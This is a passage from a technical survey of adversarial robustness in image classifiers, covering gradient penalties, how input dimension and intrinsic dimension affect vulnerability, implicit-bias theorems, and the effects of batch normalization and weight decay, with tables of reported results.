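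Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, considered earlier penalties uncompetitive on ImageNet and tried one on a Swin Transformer, an image classifier that processes images in patches and uses smooth activation functions. They penalized the L1 norm of the gradient on clean images only. They then compared the network's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with that of a network trained with three-step PGD at a budget of 4 levels.

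| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack of 1 level | 2 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At a budget of 4 levels, the penalty gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and used about 63% of the computing time. The gap in accuracy between the two methods grew from 0.4 percentage points at 1 level to 4.5 at 4 levels, as expected, since the methods are exactly equivalent only for very small budgets. The gap at the smaller budgets might have been wider if adversarial training had used those budgets too.

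The penalty's effect depended strongly on the activation function. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the same penalty to a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with ReLUs, its clean accuracy fell sharply and it gained little robustness. After they replaced the ReLUs with GeLUs, which are similar but smooth, the penalty worked almost as well as adversarial training. The score gradient of a ReLU network jumps between linear regions, so a penalty evaluated at one point contains no information about the gradient in the next region (author's explanation). The CIFAR-10 networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues responded well to gradient penalties despite their ReLUs, but the images were smaller and the attack size was only 1.3 levels.

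Adversarial training with a single gradient step can fail for a similar reason. In catastrophic overfitting, a network learns to resist the single-step attack but remains vulnerable to attacks with several steps. *SORA* (2026) describes a remedy that Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024. Their method chooses two random points within the budget and a third point on the line between them. If the loss were linear, its value at the third point would be the corresponding weighted average of its values at the other two. The method penalizes the squared difference from that average. This makes the loss closer to linear, so a single gradient step better approximates the worst perturbation.

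### Testing the first-order rule

The experiment that tested the first-order rule used ordinary 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks of identical design, with six convolutional layers, using six methods at various strengths:

- a penalty on the L1 norm of the loss gradient
- a penalty on its L2 norm
- training on an equal mix of clean images and one-step L-infinity attacks
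- the same with one-step L2 attacks
- PGD training with seven steps
- a cross-Lipschitz penalty, which acts on the differences between the score gradients of all pairs of classes

These networks fell almost on a single curve of vulnerability against gradient norm. Across the range of strengths, each gradient penalty also gave nearly the same gradient norm, vulnerability and accuracy as the one-step adversarial training that should be equivalent to it. This comparison tests the derivation more strictly than the single curve does, because it compares the two methods at the same ε.

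The L1 and L2 norms of the gradients were almost perfectly proportional across the networks, so penalizing one also reduced the other. Once the researchers rescaled the L2 budgets by √d, the L1 and L2 methods gave nearly the same results. All the methods achieved similar combinations of accuracy and robustness, except that the cross-Lipschitz penalty did worse at high strengths.

The gradient probably causes the vulnerability here, since two of the training methods act directly on the loss gradient and still protect against multi-step PGD attacks. The curve alone would not show this, because it could also arise if every method changed both the gradient and the vulnerability through some third property of the network. The evidence is strong for this architecture and for attacks of about 1.3 levels.

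The rule predicts the size of the rise in loss less accurately. On the 256 by 256 images, gradients near an image were about twice as large as at the image itself. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found this by dividing the actual rise in loss by ε, which gives the average gradient norm between an image and its attacked version. If the norm grew steadily between the two, it would have tripled by the attacked version (author's arithmetic), even though the attack changed each value by at most a fifth of a level.

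*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network's loss becomes roughly convex around an image within a few epochs of training. A convex function lies on or above its tangent, so the first-order rule underestimates the rise in loss, which fits the result above.

The loss formula can cause this curvature even when the scores are linear. If an attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.8, the total probability of the other classes doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, and the loss gradient roughly doubles with it (author's example). The loss gradient can therefore double while the score gradients stay nearly constant.

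*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* presents stronger evidence against constant gradients. Its method, ExactLine, finds every point on a straight line through the input space where a ReLU network enters a new linear region. For ordinarily trained networks, the line from an image to its sign-perturbed version typically crossed 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance on MNIST, and 1.78 times as many on CIFAR-10, as a line in a random direction.

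The paper also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients in the regions along the line, weighting each region by the length of line inside it. The average difference was more than 250%, so the gradient changed substantially as the line crossed from region to region.

This rules out a literal reading of the 2014 explanation, in which the gradient is essentially the same at the image and at its adversarial version. It is weaker evidence against the first-order rule at small budgets, because the perturbations in the ExactLine test were large enough to change the label. The paper's illustrated example uses a step of 3%. If that means 3% of the pixel range, the step is six times the budget behind the single curve and nearly 40 times the budget for the enlarged images. The rise in loss also depends only on the part of the gradient that points along the attack, which may change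 less than the whole gradient.

The single curve doesn't require a constant gradient either. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the gradient norm at the image was a stable indicator of the rise in loss throughout training. If the rule underestimates the rise by a similar factor in every network, it still ranks the networks correctly.

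## Data that fill only part of the input space

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images, which still vary in at most 3,072 directions even when the network receives 196,608 input values per image. Clean images provide no information about the other directions, so training may leave the network as sensitive to changes in those directions as it was at random initialization. This would explain how vulnerability can still grow with √d after training, although the explanation fits fully connected networks better than convolutional ones.

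### Differences that training never removes

Consider a linear classifier with one weight per input. Each image contains k copies of each of d₀ original pixels, so d = k × d₀. The starting weights are independent normal draws with mean zero and variance 1/d.

Gradient descent changes the weights on all copies of a pixel by the same amount. If the weights on two copies start at 0.03 and −0.01 and training raises them by 0.05, they end at 0.08 and 0.04. Their sum has risen from 0.02 to 0.12, but they are still 0.04 apart.

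Each weight can therefore be split into the average over its k copies and a deviation from that average. Training changes only the averages, and clean images respond only to the averages. The deviations are left over from the start. Each has variance (1 − 1/k)/d, and the average absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Adding up d of them gives an L1 norm of about √(2d(1 − 1/k)/π). An attacker who follows the signs of the deviations shifts the score by about

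ε × √(2d(1 − 1/k)/π).

The table applies this to the four sizes in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The last column gives the attack that would cancel a score of 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence with two classes (author's derivation).

| Pixels per side | d | k | Shift from leftover weights, ε = 1/255 | Levels needed to cancel a score of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 64 | 12,288 | 4 | 0.30 | 7.3 |
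| 128 | 49,152 | 16 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 64 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The attacker can also use the learned weights, so these figures understate the vulnerability, most obviously at 32 by 32.

If all the weights start at zero, the leftover part is also zero. Copies of a pixel then have equal weights throughout training, as in the smallest-norm classifier, and the extra inputs do no harm. Longer training also helps, but slowly, because the score can grow while the deviations stay fixed. Once a classifier separates the training images, its scores grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so training ten times longer adds only about 2.3 to them (author's derivation).

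The argument doesn't literally apply to a convolutional filter, because the filter uses the same weights at many positions. Suppose a filter with three weights slides along a row in which every pixel appears twice. At one position it reads a, a, b, and at the next a, b, b. The first two weights multiply the same value at the first position but different values at the second, so training can change every weight separately. In the first layer, the dilated filters of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues read only one copy from each block, so they have no surplus weights there (author's derivation).

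Leftover weights therefore don't directly explain the growth in those networks. The linear example also can't account for the measured gap between training and test gradients. A looser version of the idea may still apply to convolutional networks. The copies in their training images never differ, so the training loss doesn't penalize a strong response to differences between copies.

### Two-layer networks on a subspace

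Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of the leftover-weight argument for fully connected networks with one hidden layer. The data lie on a linear subspace that leaves ℓ of the d directions empty. Copied images are an example, with ℓ = d(1 − 1/k). Training changes only the first layer, whose weights start with variance 1/d.

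Every training step adds multiples of training images to a neuron's weights. These images have no component in the empty directions, so the weights there keep their starting values exactly. Let a be the share of hidden neurons that are active at some point on the subspace. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the part of the score gradient that lies in the empty directions has an L2 norm of at least

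√(aℓ / (2d)).

With half the neurons active, the L2 norm of the leftover gradient is 0.43 for 4 copies of each pixel and 0.50 for 64, so it hardly depends on d once most directions are empty. For copied pixels, however, the leftover gradient is spread randomly over all d inputs, so its L1 norm is about 0.8√d times its L2 norm. The effect of a sign perturbation therefore grows as √d, as in the linear example (author's derivation).

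A large gradient doesn't guarantee that the label changes, so Melamed and colleagues also constructed a perturbation. It adds up the leftover weights of all the hidden neurons, with signs that depend on their output weights. Using only the active neurons would give the gradient direction, but inactive neurons might then switch on and work against the attack. Let b be the share of neurons that are active and push the score towards the wrong class. The perturbation changes the label with high probability, and its L2 length is at most

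8√2 × |score| × √(d/ℓ) / b.

The direction is the same for every image on the subspace, apart from its sign. If ℓ is a fixed fraction of d and b doesn't shrink, the length is proportional to the score alone, while an image with ordinary pixel values has length of order √d.

The constants are large. With a score of 1 and b = 1/4, the bound is 52 for 4 copies (d = 12,288) and 46 for 64 copies (d = 196,608). An image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5 has length 55 at the smaller size and 222 at the larger, so at the smaller size the bound is almost the length of the image and guarantees little. The proof also requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) ln(m²d), where m is the number of hidden neurons, which allows about 19 neurons at the smaller size and 260 at the larger (author's arithmetic).

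Smaller starting weights reduce the problem. If their variance is 1/(2d²) instead of 1/d, the gradient in the empty directions has an L2 norm of at most 1/√d. To first order, an attacker restricted to those directions then needs a perturbation about as long as the image to cancel a score of 1.

An L2 penalty on the weights works the same way. With step size η and penalty strength λ, each step multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ, so T steps have the same effect as multiplying their initial values by (1 − ηλ)^T. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, reaching the same 1/√d bound at d = 12,288 would take about 100,000 steps (author's arithmetic). A short run with a weak penalty would leave much of the initial sensitivity in place.

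Melamed and colleagues tried smaller starting weights on three-layer networks, using random points from a 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space and MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. They attacked 200 points from each dataset. The more they shrank the first layer's starting weights, the further a point had to move to cross the boundary, both in the empty directions and under unrestricted attacks. The distance within the data subspace barely changed. These results support the mechanism well, although reducing MNIST to 32 dimensions created its empty directions artificially.

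Ordinary images satisfy the assumption only approximately. In CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions contain 90% of the variance and 216 contain 95%. In MNIST, 86 of the 784 directions contain 90% and 153 contain 95%. The other directions contain a little variation, so their weights receive small gradients. These weights would change slowly instead of staying fixed, and the result would depend on how long training lasts (author's observation).

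### When training prefers the less robust network

In other theorems, the vulnerability doesn't depend on the starting weights. These theorems rely on a result by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky about ReLU networks trained with the logistic loss in infinitesimally small steps. Once the training loss is low enough, the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of the problem of minimizing the sum of squared weights while giving every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct class.

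For a linear classifier, this is the SVM problem, and its solution is the most robust one against L2 attacks on the training examples. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) showed that small weights and robustness can conflict when the network has a hidden layer.

The simplest example has d training points, each with the value √d in one coordinate and zero in all the others. Half the points belong to each class. A robust network gives each point its own neuron, with a negative constant that keeps the neuron off near all the other points. Changing a label then takes a perturbation of length about √d/2. Dropping the constants and halving the weights gives a network with the same scores on the training points and a smaller sum of squared weights. But every training point now lies on the edge of switching on all the other neurons, so an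 attacker can switch on all the neurons of the opposite class at once and change the label with a perturbation of length 2√2. At d = 10,000, the perturbation needed falls from about 50 to about 2.8.

The general theorem concerns n training examples of length √d. Let p be the largest absolute inner product between any two of them. If p is at most some fixed fraction of d, below 1, then a network with at least n hidden neurons can be robust to perturbations of order √d. If in addition

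n ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1))

and each class has at least a fixed share of the examples, every network that training can approach is vulnerable. One perturbation of order √(d/n), added or subtracted, changes the label of every training example. The width of the network makes no difference.

For nearly orthogonal examples, n can be proportional to d and the perturbation has constant length. For random examples, n can be about √d/ln d and the length is about d^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The condition is very strict for images. If even one pair of images has an inner product of d/10, the condition allows only three training examples (author's arithmetic). Vardi and colleagues extend the theorem to larger training sets, but the condition must then hold for the examples with the smallest scores.

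Their experiments suggest that the strictness comes from the proof. They trained networks on random points with random labels for d from 100 to 1,000, with as many as d^1.5 examples, which is about 32,000 at d = 1,000. A single perturbation well below √d in length changed the predicted labels of all the examples whose scores were within 10% of the smallest, a group that included at least 92% of the training examples in every setting. The perturbation length was almost the same for widths from 100 to 8,000 neurons.

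Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed the limit of roughly d examples and proved vulnerability on test data. Their data form C clusters, and all points in a cluster have the same label. The centres have length √d, and each coordinate varies around its centre with standard deviation σ, at most 1. If p is now the largest absolute inner product between two centres, the theorem requires

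C × (p + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1) / 10.

The number of training examples must be at least C(ln d)², enough to include some from every cluster, and below an upper limit that grows faster than any power of d. Under these conditions the trained network classifies nearly all new examples correctly, but a single perturbation of order √(d/C) changes the labels it assigns to nearly all of them. Another network with at least C hidden neurons is just as accurate and withstands perturbations up to √d/8. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, would also be robust if the clusters are tight.

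The limit on C is strict here too. At d = 150,528, it rules out even two clusters when σ = 1, and allows about 300 when σ = 1/√d and the centres are orthogonal (author's arithmetic).

Both theorems show that a trained network can be fragile on a task that permits a robust one, which agrees with the evidence from copied digits. They do much less to explain why vulnerability would grow with d. The perturbation has length √(d/n) or √(d/C), and the inputs have length √d, so its relative size is 1/√n or 1/√C. If d increases while the number of examples or clusters stays the same, the guaranteed perturbation remains the same fraction of the input's length (author's deduction). A larger d matters in these theorems mainly because it allows more examples to be nearly orthogonal.

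### Intrinsic dimension in place of d

If the empty directions are irrelevant to a classifier, its vulnerability might depend on the number of directions in which the data vary. *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2016) analyses nearest-neighbour classifiers in this way.

Local intrinsic dimension measures how fast the number of data points within a distance r of an image grows with r. If doubling the distance captures eight times as many points, the local dimension is 3, because 2³ = 8. In general, if F(r) is the probability that a data point lies within distance r of the image, the local intrinsic dimension is the limit of r × F′(r)/F(r) as r approaches zero, a definition that doesn't involve the input dimension d.

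The attack moves an image in a straight line towards its j-th nearest neighbour, which may belong to another class. With enough data, that neighbour is expected to become the nearest one after the image has moved slightly more than a fraction

1 − (2j)^(−2/s)

of the distance, where s is the local intrinsic dimension. (The theorem applies when this fraction is below one half.) For the tenth nearest neighbour, the fraction is 45% at s = 10, 18% at s = 30 and 6% at s = 100. Neighbours also tend to be further away in higher dimensions, which offsets part of the decrease. For 50,000 points spread evenly through a ball, an image at the centre would have to move 0.19, 0.14 and 0.05 of the ball's radius at these values of s (author's arithmetic).

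Amsaleg and colleagues accompanied the theorem with experiments on synthetic and real data, and they presented the work again at a 2017 workshop. *High intrinsic dimensionality facilitates adversarial attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) extended it from the perspective of retrieval, the search for the items most similar to a query.

If the data lie on a flat subspace, moving an image at right angles to it adds the same amount to the squared distance from every data point, so the nearest neighbour stays the same however far the image moves (author's observation). Empty directions therefore do no harm to a nearest-neighbour classifier, though they can harm a neural network through its leftover weights. Copying pixels wouldn't make the nearest-neighbour classifier easier to fool per pixel either.

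### The gap between intrinsic dimension and d

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) attribute vulnerability to the number of unused directions, g = d − s. They first estimated s for several image collections using three methods. One applies principal component analysis to small neighbourhoods, and the other two use distances between neighbouring images.

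| Images | d | Local principal components | Maximum likelihood | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13.4 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 27.7 | 31.7 |
| Dogs and churches, 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 12 | 20.9 | 28.9 |
| Dogs and churches, 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 12 | 21.9 | 30.1 |
| Dogs and churches, 320 × 320 | 307,200 | 12 | 22.8 | 31.3 |

All the estimates of intrinsic dimension are far below d, so the difference between the two is nearly as large as d. The estimates are too rough for finer comparisons, since the methods disagree even about whether digits or CIFAR-10 photographs have the higher intrinsic dimension.

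Haldar and colleagues argue that leftover weights can't be the main cause, because Lyu and Li's theorem implies that they become negligible relative to the learned weights if training continues long enough. This is correct in the limit, but in the linear example their relative size shrinks only logarithmically with training time. Haldar and colleagues accept that leftover weights still matter in finite training.

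Their theorem assumes that each cluster is also shifted by a random amount in every direction, including those outside the main data subspace. A network can use these shifts to help recognize the clusters, so training itself gives it weights in the directions outside the subspace. Let τ be the standard deviation of the shift in each coordinate. If the C clusters are divided between the classes in a fixed ratio, then with high probability a perturbation outside the main subspace with L2 length of order s/(τ√(Cg)) can change the label. So can one that changes each coordinate by order s√(ln g)/(gτ).

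Under the assumptions, τ² is at most of order s/d. When it is of that order, the sufficient L2 length approaches a constant as d grows, while the sufficient change per coordinate shrinks roughly as 1/√d. The second result, which resembles the familiar square-root growth, depends on the scale of the data. The model spreads the same signal over more coordinates without changing its length, so a typical coordinate also shrinks as 1/√d. If each pixel kept its brightness, as it does when images are enlarged, the sufficient change per pixel wouldn't shrink (author's derivation). The theorem's setting is therefore closer to the weak features of Ribeiro and Schön than to copied pixels.

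Haldar and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data with s = 100 and increasing d. They trained networks with 2,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples and raised the attack strength until test accuracy fell to 10%. As d grew, unrestricted attacks lay less within the data subspace. Making the initial weights a hundred times smaller helped only slightly. This is some evidence against leftover weights as the cause here, but the data include cluster shifts outside the subspace, so training would favor weights there regardless of their initial size.

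They also surrounded MNIST digits with a grey border, for example enlarging the images from 28 to 34 pixels per side, which raised d from 784 to 1,156. As the border widened, the size of the L2 perturbation needed to fool the convolutional networks fell and then levelled off, and L-infinity attacks became more effective. The L2 result is more informative, because a wider border automatically allows an L-infinity attacker a perturbation with a larger L2 norm. However, the border is the same for every digit, so it contains none of the cluster shifts that the theorem requires. The networks' first fully connected layer also grew with the border.

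Haldar and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish photographs of dogs from photographs of churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. Accuracy, averaged over 30 runs, was 99% at each size, but vulnerability to PGD attacks with budgets of up to 16 levels increased with resolution. The estimated intrinsic dimension rose by less than 10% while d rose 25-fold. This result fits an explanation based on the gap between intrinsic dimension and d, but it doesn't rule out an explanation based on fine detail, because intrinsic dimension counts local directions in the data and doesn't identify which features a network relies on.

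### Which dimension matters

Amsaleg and colleagues conclude that a higher intrinsic dimension makes classifiers more vulnerable. Haldar and colleagues found the opposite when they held the input dimension d at 2,000 and increased s, the dimension of the data subspace. Fooling their networks then took stronger attacks, which they attribute to the subspace containing more information.

The two results concern different classifiers and different directions of attack, so both can be true. The simulation also changed the distance between clusters along with the gap. Its cluster centres have a typical length of √s, so quadrupling s doubles that distance. A larger perturbation would then be needed even if the number of unused directions had no effect (author's deduction). Keeping the distance constant would make the comparison fairer.

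Experiments on copied pixels provide a better test because they leave the intrinsic dimension unchanged, so intrinsic dimension alone can't explain why vulnerability grew with d in the enlarged CIFAR-10 experiment. A wide gap between d and the intrinsic dimension doesn't guarantee vulnerability, since Tanay and Griffin's linear SVM was hardly easier to fool on enlarged digits. The gap allows a network to be vulnerable, but whether it becomes vulnerable depends on its starting weights, architecture and training.

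Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training works by closing the gap, since the attacked images can lie in any of the d directions around the originals. This only partly fits the results on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. The permitted perturbations cover all d directions at any budget above zero, but the dependence on d faded gradually as the training budget grew. The distance that training covers in the unused directions, which a count of dimensions doesn't measure, must therefore matter too.

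## Batch normalization, weight decay and pooling

The networks trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images all used batch normalization and max pooling, so their vulnerability might have grown because of those choices rather than because of something general to neural networks. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) argued that batch normalization had confounded the experiment. They reported that vulnerability stopped depending on the input dimension d when they used weight decay instead. Their results support the claim about weight decay much better than the claim about batch normalization.

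### What the two techniques do

Batch normalization acts on a mini-batch, the group of images that a network processes together in one training step. For each neuron, it subtracts the mean of the neuron's values over the mini-batch and divides by their standard deviation. For example, values of 2, 4, 6 and 8 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Two learned numbers per neuron then rescale and shift the result. After training, the network normally uses stored means and standard deviations, so an image's predicted label doesn't depend on the other images in the batch. Batch normalization often makes training faster and less sensitive to its settings.

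Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which in plain gradient descent is the same as the L2 penalty discussed earlier. Galloway and colleagues explain its effect by writing a linear score as the L2 norm of the weights times the image's signed distance from the decision boundary. When the norm is large, the loss is almost zero for any image safely on the correct side, so the misclassified images largely determine the boundary's position. When weight decay keeps the norm small, every image has a similar influence, and the boundary tends to lie farther from typical images.

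Copying each pixel k times multiplies all distances between images by √k, so larger images need stronger weight decay to keep the loss on the same scale.

### A linear classifier on enlarged digits

Galloway and colleagues first trained a single linear layer, without batch normalization, on MNIST digits enlarged from 28 pixels per side to 56, 84 and 112 by copying pixels. They attacked it with a sign perturbation of 0.1, measured after scaling pixel values to unit variance. With the usual MNIST standard deviation of 0.31, that is about 8 of 255 pixel levels (author's conversion).

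They reported the results for larger digits as ratios to the 28 by 28 results. The last two columns of the table show these ratios as percentages.

| Pixels per side | Accuracy under attack, no decay | Accuracy under attack, with decay | Decay strength λ | Loss under attack, no decay | √d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 53.9% | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| 56 | 18% | 53% | 0.01 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 84 | 5% | 52% | 0.0225 | 4.2 | 3 |
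| 112 | 5% | 54% | 0.05 | 6.0 | 4 |

Without weight decay, the model became far more vulnerable to attack as the input dimension d grew, even though it had no batch normalization. With weight decay, accuracy under attack was nearly the same at all three larger image sizes. Clean accuracy at 112 by 112 with weight decay was about 91.2%, slightly below the 92.4% for the original digits.

This fits the earlier analysis of copied pixels, which implies that λ should grow in proportion to d. From 56 to 84 pixels per side, d and λ both grew by a factor of 2.25. At 112 pixels per side, λ was slightly higher than proportional growth would give.

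The training settings may explain part of the growth without weight decay. Each training step changes all k copies of a pixel's weight by the same amount, so their sum changes k times as much as a single weight would. The learning rate was the same at every image size, so training at 112 by 112 was equivalent to training on the original digits with a learning rate 16 times higher (author's derivation). That may be why the loss grew faster than √d.

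### Batch normalization and decay in the same network

The second experiment used a network with two hidden ReLU layers, with or without batch normalization in one of them. The attack was like PGD but started from the original image, and it took 100 small steps within the same budget of 0.1. Galloway and colleagues reused the decay strengths from the linear model without further tuning.

| Pixels per side | λ | Clean, no batch norm | Under attack, no batch norm | Clean, batch norm | Under attack, batch norm |
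|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0 | 97.95% | 66.7% | 97.88% | 22.9% |
| 56 | 0 | 98.19% | 53.2% | 98.22% | 8.6% |
| 84 | 0 | 98.27% | 47.6% | 98.28% | 6.1% |
| 56 | 0.01 | 97.62% | 87.9% | 96.23% | 66.2% |
| 84 | 0.0225 | 96.99% | 87.9% | 93.30% | 65.1% |

Removing batch normalization made the network much more robust at every size, but accuracy under attack still fell from 66.7% to 47.6% as the digits grew. Adding weight decay kept accuracy under attack almost constant between 56 and 84 pixels per side. Even with batch normalization, it fell by only 1.1 percentage points over that range, which is close to the measurement error. Weight decay therefore seems to remove the dependence on the input dimension d, while batch normalization makes the network more vulnerable at any d.

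The losses lead to the same conclusion. From 28 to 84 pixels per side without weight decay, the loss under attack grew by a factor of 2.2 without batch normalization and 2.3 with it. Batch normalization multiplied this loss by a nearly constant factor of 3.2, 3.5 and 3.4 at the three sizes (author's arithmetic).

Weight decay can remove the trend even in a layer followed by batch normalization. Halving all of a neuron's weights has no effect in such a layer, because the normalization restores the scale, but decay still shrinks what remains of the initial weights relative to the learned ones.

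Only networks at two image sizes, neither of them 28 by 28, were trained with weight decay, so the claim of independence from input dimension rests on a 2.25-fold range of d. The number of hidden neurons was half the input dimension, so the largest network had about 81 times as many weights as the smallest (author's arithmetic). Galloway and colleagues report the same trends for layers of constant width but give no figures.

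Weight decay also reduced accuracy more here than in the linear model. At 84 by 84, it raised the error on clean digits from 1.7% to 3.0% without batch normalization, and from 1.7% to 6.7% with it. These are large increases for digits. A decay strength tuned for this network might have reduced accuracy less.

Galloway and colleagues didn't repeat the enlarged CIFAR-10 experiment, so they didn't test their claim that batch normalization had confounded it. They also describe the square-root theorem as an analysis of batch-normalized networks, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used batch normalization in their experiments, not in their proof.

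### Convolutional networks at a fixed image size

There is much more evidence that batch normalization increases vulnerability when d is fixed. Galloway and colleagues trained an eight-layer VGG-type convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 20-step PGD, with a budget of about 2 levels (author's conversion). Batch normalization raised clean accuracy from 87.9% to 88.7% but lowered accuracy under attack from 52.9% to 35.7%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it lowered accuracy under attack from 27.1% to 10%. For four pairs of VGG networks already trained on ImageNet, the share of attacked images with the correct label among the top five guesses was 8.5 to 11 percentage points lower with batch normalization.

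In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) found the same effect in VGG and residual networks on all three datasets. With a budget of one level, a 50-layer residual network kept 49.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without batch normalization and 36.6% or less with it, depending on the attack. They also tried layer, instance and group normalization, which calculate their statistics within a single image. Each of these lowered accuracy under L2 attacks in every network they tested, compared with no normalization.

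Newer work also finds that removing batch normalization can improve robustness, though the reported side effects differ. In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. Without batch normalization, accuracy under PGD rose from 13.57% to 23.56%, and clean accuracy rose from 59.28% to 74.06%. They attribute the problem to the different statistics of clean and attacked images, which are difficult to represent with a single normalization layer. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) also reports greater robustness after removing batch normalization, but with a noticeable loss of performance on test images.

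However, Sridhar, Sitawarin and Wagner (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Training Instability with Batch Normalization*, found that batch normalization makes adversarial training more stable. This is an advantage when a network would otherwise train badly. In experiments by Galloway and colleagues, the deepest VGG network that would train on CIFAR-10 from a standard initialization without batch normalization had 13 layers.

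All these comparisons are between networks trained on the same images with and without normalization. They confirm that the networks differ in vulnerability, but not that normalization affects how vulnerability grows with the input dimension d.

### Why normalization might enlarge gradients

Galloway and colleagues connect their results to *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019). Mean-field theory describes very wide networks with random weights, in which each neuron's input is approximately normally distributed. Yang and colleagues proved that batch normalization makes gradients in deep fully connected networks grow exponentially with the number of layers. For ReLU networks and large mini-batches, the squared gradient norm grows by a factor of π/(π − 1), about 1.47, per layer.

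A short calculation gives the same factor (author's sketch). If a ReLU's input has mean zero and variance 1, its output has a mean square of 1/2. Without batch normalization, He initialization doubles the mean square in the next layer, restoring it to 1. The ReLU also blocks half of the squared gradient, which cancels the doubling. Batch normalization first subtracts the average output, which removes 1/π of the mean square. This leaves a variance of 0.34, so restoring it to 1 multiplies it by 2.93 instead of 2. The ReLU still halves the squared gradient, so the net factor is 1.47.

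The gradient itself therefore grows by a factor of 1.21 per layer, or 4.6 over 8 layers and about 14,000 over 50 (author's arithmetic). None of these factors depends on d, so the theory fits the finding that batch normalization raised the loss on attacked digits by a similar factor at every image size. It doesn't explain the size of the effect, because the loss under attack more than tripled in a network with only one normalized layer.

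The theory also predicts a strong dependence on depth, but the trained networks did not show one. With batch normalization, VGG networks of 13, 16 and 19 layers had 28.5%, 28.9% and 30.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues themselves found that gradients become far more even across layers after a single training step. The gradient explosion at initialization is therefore a weak explanation for vulnerability after training.

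Galloway and colleagues also propose that normalization discards information. Replacing one image in a mini-batch changes the network's internal values for all the others, and stacked layers amplify the change. In a deep linear network with random weights, they showed that batch normalization mixed up points from two concentric circles by the 14th layer. But images stop influencing one another once a batch-normalized network uses stored statistics, and they never do so under layer normalization, yet both kinds of network are vulnerable (author's observation).

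*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) instead attributes the vulnerability to the stored statistics, because attacked images shift the distribution of values inside the network. This can't be the full explanation either if normalization methods without stored statistics have a similar effect. Benz and colleagues suggest that normalization helps a network learn features that predict the label well but change easily under small perturbations. They also found that, throughout ordinary training, the input gradient changed direction more between nearby points in normalized networks than in unnormalized ones. This observation is useful because it doesn't depend on the network's depth or on how the network calculates its statistics.

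Exploding gradients can be avoided in at least some batch-normalized networks. In *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, Meterez, Joudaki and colleagues (2023) constructed one with linear activations whose gradients stay bounded at any depth, provided the inputs are linearly independent.

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved a worst-case result in the other direction. With batch normalization, a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth even if every weight matrix only rotates or reflects its input. This constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in the network's output and the change in its input. The proof uses specially chosen weights and two almost identical inputs, one of which varies in fewer directions than the other. Repeated normalization magnifies the tiny extra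 variation until the outputs are far apart.

This suggests that noise should do more harm when it adds directions that the original input lacks. Soleymani and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where such noise reduced accuracy much more than equally strong noise within the original directions. Copying pixels creates many unused directions, so normalization could in principle interact with d. But the theorem is about depth, and the digit experiment showed little sign of such an interaction.

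### Average pooling

Average pooling replaces a group of neurons with their mean. Unlike strided convolutions, it falls outside the square-root theorem, because its weights are fixed.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved a separate theorem for average pooling in networks with random weights. If a layer averages over groups of *a* inputs, each connection has a weight of 1/*a* and contributes a factor of 1/*a*² to the mean squared gradient along a path. A random connection into a ReLU neuron with *a* inputs contributes a factor of 1/*a*. Pooling therefore divides the mean squared gradient by *a* and the gradient's L2 norm by √*a*. With several pooling layers, the norm is divided by the square root of the product of their group sizes. The theorem requires that the groups within a layer do not overlap.

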